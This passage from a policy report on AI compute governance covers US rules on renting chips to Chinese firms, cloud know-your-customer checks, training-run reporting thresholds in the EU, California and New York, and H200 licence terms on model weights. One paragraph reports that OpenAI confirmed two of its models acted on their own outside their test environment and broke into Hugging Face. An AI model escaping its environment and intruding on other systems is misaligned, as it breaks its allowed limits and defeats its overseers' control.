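| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.6 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4.8 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 14 months |
| Kimi K3 | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^25 | 14 to 30 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 60 years |

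V4-Pro's run would take 10 months at 50 per cent utilisation and 20 months at 25 per cent. The chips are rated twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the run would take seven months if utilisation stayed at 35 per cent. But utilisation would probably be lower, as it was for V3 when measured against the 8-bit rating, so 14 months is more realistic.

The threshold is low enough to obstruct a developer that wants to match V4-Pro quickly using one rented site. Unemployment Labs estimates that DeepSeek used six or seven times as many Blackwell chips as the threshold allows. But a developer could still train a model like V4-Flash in under four months without its compute provider needing a licence. The threshold limits the number of chips but not how long a customer uses them, so a patient developer can accumulate any amount of compute.

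Better methods will weaken the limit unless BIS lowers the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then a year from now matching today's V4-Pro at the threshold will take less than five months, and a year later it will take about seven weeks.

A developer could also rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres. This would help little with one large training run, because the chips must exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites could make them "linked". But most of a developer's compute goes to experiments, synthetic data and other work that it can divide among separate sites. It could move that work to small rented clusters and keep its best machines for the main run.

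### Five more countries, and the chip factories

The November rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports on the transactions. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly.

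The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. Amazon can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the country licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. But the exemption covers only the country requirement, so Amazon would still have to consider the separate limit on renting to Chinese companies.

The rule also covers chips that Chinese firms design and other companies make. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), BIS requires chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip. They can overcome this presumption if, for example, BIS has approved the designer or a trusted packager confirms that the chip has too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor. The 2026 rule removes some of these options when the designer or its parent company is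 in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order AI chips from TSMC by passing them off as something else.

### The government's reasons and the objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls the rental restriction a "logical extension" of the existing controls. If a Chinese company can't buy a chip because of what it might do with it, BIS sees little sense in letting it use the same chip over the internet. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) adds that cloud computing has made such access increasingly practical. BIS says it is concerned about models that could support foreign militaries and intelligence services, including through weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Its summary of the rule doesn't list open-weight release as a reason.

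Data-centre operators are likely to dispute how BIS treats their past business. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legal status of data centres that already served Chinese companies "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have a reasonable complaint if BIS now treated those arrangements as violations. The firm also advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked sites. An operator with many locations may have to separate its Chinese customers' computing from everyone else's.

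The choice of countries has attracted criticism too. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that BIS gives no country-by-country evidence of diversion and doesn't show that more licensing would work better than enforcing the old rules. Singapore and Malaysia have large electronics and data-centre industries, so many lawful buyers will now have to wait for licences.

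BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. The government put the rule into force before taking public comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, explains that the government relied on a 2018 export control law to skip the usual notice. This gave companies less time to stockpile chips, but BIS set the threshold before hearing from the operators who must apply it.

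### How well can BIS enforce the rules?

BIS has few resources for policing a worldwide trade. Its 2024 budget of about $191 million had to cover every kind of controlled product. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Nvidia and just one company, Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of export violations. BIS therefore depends heavily on sellers and data centres to check their own customers.

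BIS has also been reluctant to shut down chips already in use. When it issued its reminder about company headquarters in May 2026, it told data centres that had received chips without a required licence that they could keep using them until further notice, according to Hogan Lovells. This avoided sudden disruption for their customers, but it also meant that a data centre could still benefit from breaking the rule.

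Under the November rule, BIS can pressure governments as well as companies. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. It can also put foreign companies on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts their access to American technology. The rule is only weeks old, so it is not yet known whether BIS will use these powers against a partner such as Singapore.

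Nvidia is starting to do some of the monitoring itself. On 30 November it announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that the software can track processors for US government audits.

### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon write stricter controls into law. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the bills for the first time on 3 December. Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. As of 4 December, Congress had neither released the final text nor voted on it.

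| Bill | Main provisions, as Faisal describes them |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restricts remote access; gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from firms such as ASML; gives allies 150 days to align their own controls |

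The AI Overwatch Act would make policy harder to reverse. The government banned the H20 and allowed it again within three months, without a vote in Congress. Under the Act, neither BIS nor the president could allow Blackwell chips to be sold to China during the ban, and Congress would have a chance to stop other sales.

Opponents object that such limits hurt American companies. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill, that would not harm the AI chip industry. The Chinese government denounced the measures in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Nvidia successfully lobbied against a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, in 2025, but a senator said at a hearing that the company claimed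 to support the current legislation.

BIS often can't tell where a chip is after it leaves the United States, and the Chip Security Act addresses this basic weakness of the controls. One way to check a chip's location is to have a trusted server send it a message and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another machine could answer for it. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since an ordinary network delay could have caused it.

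The Commerce Department might choose a weaker method. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", but periodic inspections would satisfy that requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could prepare for inspections unless they were random or came at very short notice. For example, a smuggler could borrow chips for the day of the count.

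Even perfect location tracking would not reveal who was using a chip. A B200 that never leaves Malaysia would pass every location check while a developer in Shenzhen trained a model on it. To enforce the limit on renting, BIS needs data centre operators to know who their customers are and who owns those customers.

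## Can cloud providers tell who is training a large model?

A cloud provider can find out who its customers are and work out from billing records whether a customer has rented enough chips to train a large model. With more technical data, it can make a good guess at whether the chips are training a model or doing other work. It can't tell how capable the model will be or whether the customer will publish the weights. US officials have tried since 2021 to make cloud providers check their customers, but their main proposal apparently never took effect.

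### Borrowing from the banks

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks come from banking, where they help governments find money launderers and people who finance terrorism. US banks must identify their customers and the ultimate owners of client companies, look more closely at risky customers, monitor accounts and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out AI chips.

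Under the proposed scheme, a provider would collect a customer's proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and check them against government registries. It would also identify the customer's beneficial owners, meaning the people who control the company or own at least 25 per cent of it. Warning signs would include money from an unclear source, managers who also work for research institutes in a country of concern, and an order for far more compute than the leading models need. The provider would record which customers it served and which it refused, and would tell the government about any customer that fitted an official "high-risk" profile.

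These duties would apply only to customers whose compute use exceeded a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting it at the amount used to train GPT-4 and reviewing it regularly. The provider would watch for customers who reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who reached the full amount without passing the checks. The threshold would already need revising, since training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took less than half of GPT-4's compute. DeepSeek's total use might still have exceeded the threshold, because Egan and Heim estimate that developers can use two to four times as much compute in total as the final training run requires.

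Renting out chips gives a government finer control than selling them, because a provider can stop serving a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. Egan and Heim therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They preferred to let most of these customers rent American chips while being monitored, and to require a licence only when companies on the Entity List rent large amounts of compute. BIS's later rule, from November 2026, is stricter and also requires chip suppliers to look into who will use a data centre.

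The history of banking suggests that such duties achieve little without enforcement. Regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

### The 2021 order and the 2024 proposal

The US government first pursued identity checks for cloud customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could obtain any records. On the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign account holder. Providers would have to record each customer's name, national identification number and means of payment, and the internet address and time of each login. The order also let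 the department ban or restrict accounts from particular countries or people.

The department missed its deadline by two and a half years. By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) had extended the plan to AI. Providers would have to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* of January 2024 combined the two orders. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, American providers and foreign resellers of their services would have needed written programmes for identifying foreign customers. They would also have had to report large training runs that they knew about. The Commerce Secretary would set the technical definition of a large model later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes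 Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the original basis for the reports on AI training. His own 2021 order remains in effect. A March 2026 presidential notice on GovInfo lists it among the measures taken under a national emergency that is still in force. The Commerce Department could therefore finish the part of the rule about identity checks, but there is no sign that it has. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a page that matches proposed rules with final ones, listed no final version as of February 2026.

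Even if finished, the rule would have only indirectly limited who can publish a model. It covered foreign customers of American providers and their resellers, so it left out American developers and foreign companies renting out their own machines. It also did not require providers to stop anyone from training a model unless the department had restricted a customer or country over hacking.

### The Remote Access Security Act

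Members of Congress have instead proposed giving the government clearer power over renting itself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it regulate exports but does not explicitly mention access over a network, as Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden point out in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025). Their bill would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. BIS could then presumably require a licence when a developer in Beijing rented chips in Texas, a case the November rule appears not to cover.

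The House passed its version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to the bill tracker The Lobby. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where the tracker Congress Docket still listed it in June. Congressional leaders plan to attach three other bills to the defence bill, but not this one. One of the three, the AI Overwatch Act, also restricts remote access.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the government decide who may rent chips, but providers would still have to recognise those customers. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act of June 2026, would help by letting providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, 2026, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*).

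### What a provider can see

Cloud providers seldom look at their customers' code or data, and many promise not to. They still collect a lot of other information to bill customers and keep their machines running. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues examined providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find out what information they hold.

| Information | Does the provider collect it? | What it helps to establish |
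|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Who the customer is |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | The largest training run the customer could have done |
| Power use, traffic between machines | Yes | The kind of work, and roughly how much |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers do | The same, more precisely |
| Code, training data, settings | No | What the customer is training, and on what |

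A cloud provider can estimate how much computation a customer has run from the bill alone, without looking at anything the customer has stored. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 B200s for 70 days. At their rated speed for 16-bit numbers, the chips could perform at most 2.7 × 10^25 operations. At 35 per cent utilisation they would perform about 9.5 × 10^24, almost exactly what V4-Pro took. Customers would also find it very hard to falsify billing data, because the provider generates it.

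However, the same chips could have trained one large model, trained fifty small ones, or run a model for the public. A provider has to look at how the machines behave to tell which. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the outside internet. A model that serves the public exchanges data with its users all day, and demand for it rises and falls.

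Reinforcement learning probably makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because the chips spend much of a training run generating text, just as they do when they serve users. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning than they did in 2024, when Heim and colleagues described the signs of training.

### How accurate are the tests?

Researchers have tested whether software can classify computing jobs from such signals. The best-known data come from a computing centre at MIT and cover more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these data distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95 per cent accuracy. Other teams did about as well with different kinds of high-performance computing, some using only the chips' power draw.

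These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a provider could pick out a frontier training run. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware set-ups and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work, or published a false-positive rate for detecting AI training from power use. A climate simulation, for example, can also draw a lot of power for weeks, so a provider could mistake it for training.

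Even an error rate of 5 per cent could also produce mostly false alarms, because frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a provider handles 1,000 big jobs in a year, and ten of them are frontier training runs. A classifier that is wrong 5 per cent of the time would catch nine or ten of those runs, but it would also flag about 50 of the other 990 jobs. About five out of six alarms would be false, and each might lead the provider to wrongly report a customer to the government.

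Heim and colleagues suggest a more careful procedure, in which the provider would look only at customers with enough connected chips to train a frontier model, verify their identities and ask what the chips are for. The provider would then check their answers with the classifier and follow up when the result was unclear. This would work better than scanning everyone, since few customers rent chips on that scale and the provider's sales staff have usually negotiated with them already.

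### Purpose, capability and publication

None of these signals reveals what a model can do. Two runs of the same size can produce models with very different abilities, depending on the methods and data. A customer can tell the provider what the model is for, but the provider has few ways to check.

The provider also can't tell whether the customer will publish the weights. The customer may not decide until months after training ends, and will probably copy the weights out of the data centre either way to run the model on its own machines. Identity checks can therefore support a rule about who may train a model, but a rule about publication would need a further commitment from the customer. BIS has already made KYC checks a condition of its H200 licences, so a licence can carry duties of this general kind.

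Technology may eventually let customers prove more about their work without exposing it. Some chips, including the H100, have a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, which can certify what software ran inside it. A developer might use it to prove that its model got a particular score on a particular safety test, while keeping the weights and data secret. Heim and colleagues caution that these methods still lack full validation in commercial use.

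Checks on cloud customers become much less useful once the weights are public. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) contrasts the few large, identifiable customers who train models with the enormous number of small, often automated requests from people using them. Users of open-weight models may not need a big cloud provider.

### Privacy, cost and competition

Customers have good reasons to object to providers monitoring their work for a government. AI developers keep valuable trade secrets on rented machines, and foreign customers may fear that American officials will see them. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive data-sharing agreements between the EU and the US because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Egan and Heim reply that providers can count compute from billing records they already hold. This is a fair answer to objections about counting compute,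 but a less convincing one to objections about collecting owners' home addresses or monitoring chips in detail. It also doesn't justify the 2024 proposal, which would have required providers to identify every foreign customer, however small.

The cost of KYC depends heavily on the threshold. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expect their scheme to cost far less, because it would affect only a few customers of a few rich companies. Microsoft, one of them, had called for KYC. But a threshold low enough to catch V4-Pro would also cover clusters of about 2,000 Blackwell chips, which cost about $140 million at the price Unemployment Labs assumes. Many smaller cloud companies could afford such a cluster but would find it harder than Microsoft to pay for a compliance department. Heim and colleagues accept that extra duties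 could strengthen the largest providers by keeping small rivals out.

Strict checks in one country may also send business to another. Egan and Heim expected American rules to matter worldwide at first, because American companies owned most of the large data centres, but expected the customers who cared most about privacy to leave over time. They recommend a common standard among allies, modelled on the work of the international body that sets rules against money laundering. They also say the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries that refused to take part, a step that Heim and colleagues also consider. Neither measure would directly affect Chinese developers who rent from Alibaba or Tencent at home, though chip controls do limit what those clouds can offer.

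Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are weakest where the developer owns the data centre. Google and Meta train models on their own machines, so no outside company checks them, and Meta has published the weights of its Llama models. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented from companies that also invested in them, which gives both sides a reason to overlook a violation. Heim and colleagues propose treating a company's internal computing division as a provider with the same duties as any other. They also recommend outside inspections and whistleblower protection, because such a division has a strong incentive to help its own company file false reports. Without those safeguards, a government has to rely on the developer to report a training run in a private data centre.

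## What do training-run reporting rules catch, and what do they miss?

Reporting rules make developers tell an authority, or the public, about models trained with more than a set amount of compute. They catch the largest American companies, which mostly keep their weights private. They largely miss the Chinese developers who publish their weights, because those developers use less compute. The main training run of DeepSeek's V4-Pro used a tenth of the compute that triggers the rules in California and New York. It also fell just short of the European Union's threshold, though later training probably put the model above it.

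### The lapsed federal rules

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first American reporting threshold. It applied to companies that were training or planned to train a "dual-use foundation model". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the definition, which included broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. In practice, companies had to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Belfield explains that companies had to notify the government before a large run, describe how they protected it from intruders and thieves, and share the results of safety tests.

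The order also covered large computing clusters. Ansari gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed. The 2,100 or so Blackwell chips that could train V4-Pro in two months would together reach about a twentieth of that threshold.

In September 2024, BIS proposed making these reports quarterly. They would have covered companies' large runs and clusters, including those planned for the next six months. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the rule, and BIS doesn't appear to have revived it. Ansari takes the order as evidence that a government can administer such reports, but nobody learned how accurate they would be if a developer wanted to mislead.

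No federal law seems to have replaced the order by December 2026. A bipartisan House draft from June would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In July, Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, "could become" the first comprehensive federal framework. The existing federal review of new models is voluntary.

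### The EU, California and New York

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| First notice of a new model | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or expecting to | A public report, no later than release | A public report, no later than release |
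| Who receives reports of serious incidents | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours |
| What the authorities can do | Demand documents, test the model, restrict its sale or use, fine the developer | Seek civil penalties | Seek penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

Only the EU requires developers to report a training run before they release the model. The duty to notify extends to the planning stage because a company has to reserve chips well in advance and can usually foresee that a run will cross the threshold, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The notice must state the estimated compute and how the company calculated it, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*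 reports.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model above its training-compute threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of parameters or the size of its dataset (Paul, Weiss, *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations*). Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

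California's law does not appear to require developers to report a training run as such. The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), instead requires a "transparency report" before or when the developer deploys the model. "Deploy" includes making a model available for "modification" or "copying", so it covers publishing the weights. The law also treats theft of the weights as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury, but a developer that publishes the same weights on purpose only has to produce the transparency report.

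How much a developer must report depends on its revenue. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, summarise its risk assessments in its transparency report, and send summaries about its internal use of models to the state, usually every three months. A smaller developer above the compute threshold only has to publish basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses, and report any serious incidents. An open-weight developer with little revenue could therefore train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and release its weights without publishing a risk assessment.

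New York copied California's compute and revenue tests, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) also bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contacts, and a company that fails to file pays $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but nothing in the text lets officials reject a complete statement because a model is dangerous.

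Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. Illinois was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the three state laws together as essentially a national framework.

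### Which side of the line is V4-Pro on?

V4-Pro's main training run took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP by the standard formula, 3 per cent below the EU threshold. Training on about one trillion more tokens would have brought it up to the threshold.

However, the count also includes compute used outside the main run. The AI Act's preamble counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as part of training compute. When a developer distils a model from a larger one, the Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to train the larger model, according to Technology's Legal Edge. By that logic, V4-Pro's total should also include the compute DeepSeek used to train the separate specialist models that V4-Pro learned to imitate.

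V4-Pro's gap to the EU threshold is about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If DeepSeek had spent only 0.2 per cent of the model's GPU-hours on post-training, as it did with V3, the model would still fall short. But 2,000 B200s could close the gap in five days, even at the low utilisation typical of reinforcement learning. The formula also slightly undercounts the compute for models trained on long texts, such as V4-Pro. V4-Pro is therefore very probably over the threshold. This matters to an open-weight developer because the Act excuses free and open-source models from some documentation duties only if they don't pose a systemic risk.

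California also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but this makes no practical difference to V4-Pro. Its post-training would have had to use more than nine times as much compute as its main run to reach the threshold. Kimi K3's main run used at most about a fifth of the threshold. Grok 4, whose weights xAI keeps private, used about five times the threshold.

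### Why use compute as a measure of danger?

Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so they and the government can use a compute threshold to identify which runs need attention. Regulating models by what they can do would be more direct, but Belfield objects that developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then someone could have stolen the weights. A compute threshold also spares small companies. Belfield expected that only a few firms would carry out frontier runs, once or twice a year each, and that complying would cost little compared with the run itself.

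A compute threshold is convenient, but it sometimes covers a weaker model and misses a better one. GPT-4 is over the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3, a better model, was trained with only a third of the threshold amount.

Such cases will become more common as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take less than 10^25 in a little over two years. Defenders of thresholds reply that governments can update them, but these defenders tend to favor raising them. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically. Belfield expected thresholds to rise so that they would cover only a few frontier systems.

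Raising the threshold makes sense if the aim is to watch the leading companies, but to know who can publish a model with a particular dangerous ability, the threshold has to fall every year and will cover more and more small developers. SB 53's findings partly acknowledge this problem, stating that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and need further legislation. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page says the department must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check.

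Thresholds also leave out the computing power used to run a model after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. In Ansari's example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass might take perhaps only 10^24 if it could make repeated attempts. Sara Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are shortsighted. Others, including Pistillo and colleagues, still find them practical if regulators also test models' abilities and monitor them after release, and Ansari considers them a useful first screen. That seems right for closed models, since a regulator can question the company that runs them. Once the weights are public, any user with enough chips can add computing power, and no developer can report it.

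### Can anyone check the numbers?

The EU and the states rely on developers to count their own compute. A developer could understate its token count or leave out some of its post-training. Outsiders' estimates are too rough to show whether a model as close to the threshold as V4-Pro exceeds it.

Better measurement is technically possible. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters that record how many operations they perform. But Nvidia built them for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's firmware can tamper with them, so they are weak evidence against a developer determined to cheat. If a developer rents its chips, an authority could compare the developer's report with the provider's billing records. Training spread over many small sites could escape registration.

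The existing laws rely on more traditional checks. California and New York prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). These measures may work well against a company with hundreds of American employees and a lot to lose in court, but they are much less likely to expose a false token count reported by a developer in Hangzhou.

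Foreign developers can also ignore the rules. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and an American state has little power over a company with no staff or assets there. The EU has more leverage because it can restrict access to a large market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. For a company with modest revenue, €15 million would be a substantial penalty, about the cost of the GPU time for V4-Pro's main run. But the EU would have to collect the fine, and neither a fine nor a sales ban would recall weights already published.

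### Do the reports limit anyone?

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a model. The state laws mainly produce information, as their supporters intend. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 is meant to give policymakers evidence about risks while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also considers mandatory transparency the right place to start.

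For open weights, though, the information may come too late to serve as a warning. A developer can meet California's requirements by posting its transparency report and its weights at the same time. Officials might learn something earlier from the quarterly summaries, but only large developers submit these, and they cover risks from internal use of models. New York's law may give officials earlier warning, because it lets the new office write rules for additional reporting, which could perhaps include notice of planned training runs.

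The EU comes closest to a real limit. If a developer gives notice at the planning stage, the Commission can use the months of training and post-training to ask questions, and it can restrict a model it finds too risky. But it may lack the capacity to do this. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October, the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

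An incident just before the new powers took effect showed how badly a reporting system can work. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had acted on their own outside their test environment and broken into the hosting site Hugging Face. According to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post.

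Even a prompt and honest report limits a developer only if the authority can withhold something the developer needs. The EU can deny access to its market, which matters less to a company that gives its model away. Belfield would have governments withhold advanced chips, which every developer needs before it has any weights to publish.

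## Could chip licences and cloud contracts forbid publishing weights?

An exporting government could make buyers promise not to publish weights in return for chips, and a cloud provider could write the same promise into its contracts. The United States has come close to this since January 2026, when its licence terms for selling Nvidia's H200 to China began restricting what cloud companies and their customers may do with weights trained on the chips. But these terms do not cover developers who buy chips only for their own use. If a developer breaks its promise and publishes, the government can do little except refuse it more chips.

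### What an H200 buyer must promise

The January rule offers exporters case-by-case review instead of near-certain refusal, provided that they certify a long list of facts about the chips, the buyer and the buyer's own customers. The chips must stay below the speed and memory limits that admit the H200 and exclude the B200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added these conditions:

| Subject | Condition |
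|---|---|
| Volume | China and Macau may receive at most half as much computing power, in chips of the same model, as US customers have received |
| American supply | The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them |
| Testing | An independent US laboratory must check the specifications of every shipment, though it may test a sample |
| Use | No military, military-intelligence or weapons uses |
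| Security | The buyer must describe how it screens remote users and protects the building |
| Remote users | The exporter must list intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries |
| Weights | Cloud companies and their customers may not transfer weights trained on the chips to users the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees |

Most of these conditions have little to do with open weights. The volume cap protects America's lead in total computing power, but it is far too loose to stop a single developer from getting the chips it needs. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send half a million to China. DeepSeek would need about 5,700 of them to repeat V4-Pro's main training run in two months.

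The condition on weights requires the exporter to verify that a cloud company and its customers "will not transfer model weights trained on the AI commodities" to users not listed in the licence. When a developer posts weights for anyone to download, almost none of the recipients are listed. Read literally, the condition therefore forbids a developer who rents licensed H200s from publishing weights without permission. But BIS doesn't mention publication, and a developer could argue that "transfer" means giving the file to a particular customer.

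The condition also applies only if the buyer or user of the chips rents out computing power. Alibaba runs a large cloud business and publishes its own models, so the condition seems to cover models it trains on licensed H200s. A company that bought the same chips only to train its own models could publish those models freely. This is odd if the aim is to control where the weights go, but BIS may instead have been thinking about foreign armies renting computers. Another condition bars cloud companies from giving military users remote access to "any algorithm trained on" the chips. Publishing the weights would defeat the purpose of that condition, since an army could download the model and run it on its own machines.

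The terms have little effect for now because Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence, but they show that BIS is willing to use a chip licence to control the weights produced on the chips.

### The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights

A year earlier, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried to control weights directly. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, combined a worldwide licensing scheme for chips with the first US export control on AI model weights.

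The control covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, this threshold was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, so it affected no existing model. Companies based in the United States and 18 close partner countries could receive such weights without a licence if they stored them securely outside the arms-embargoed countries. BIS would by default deny licences to companies based anywhere else.

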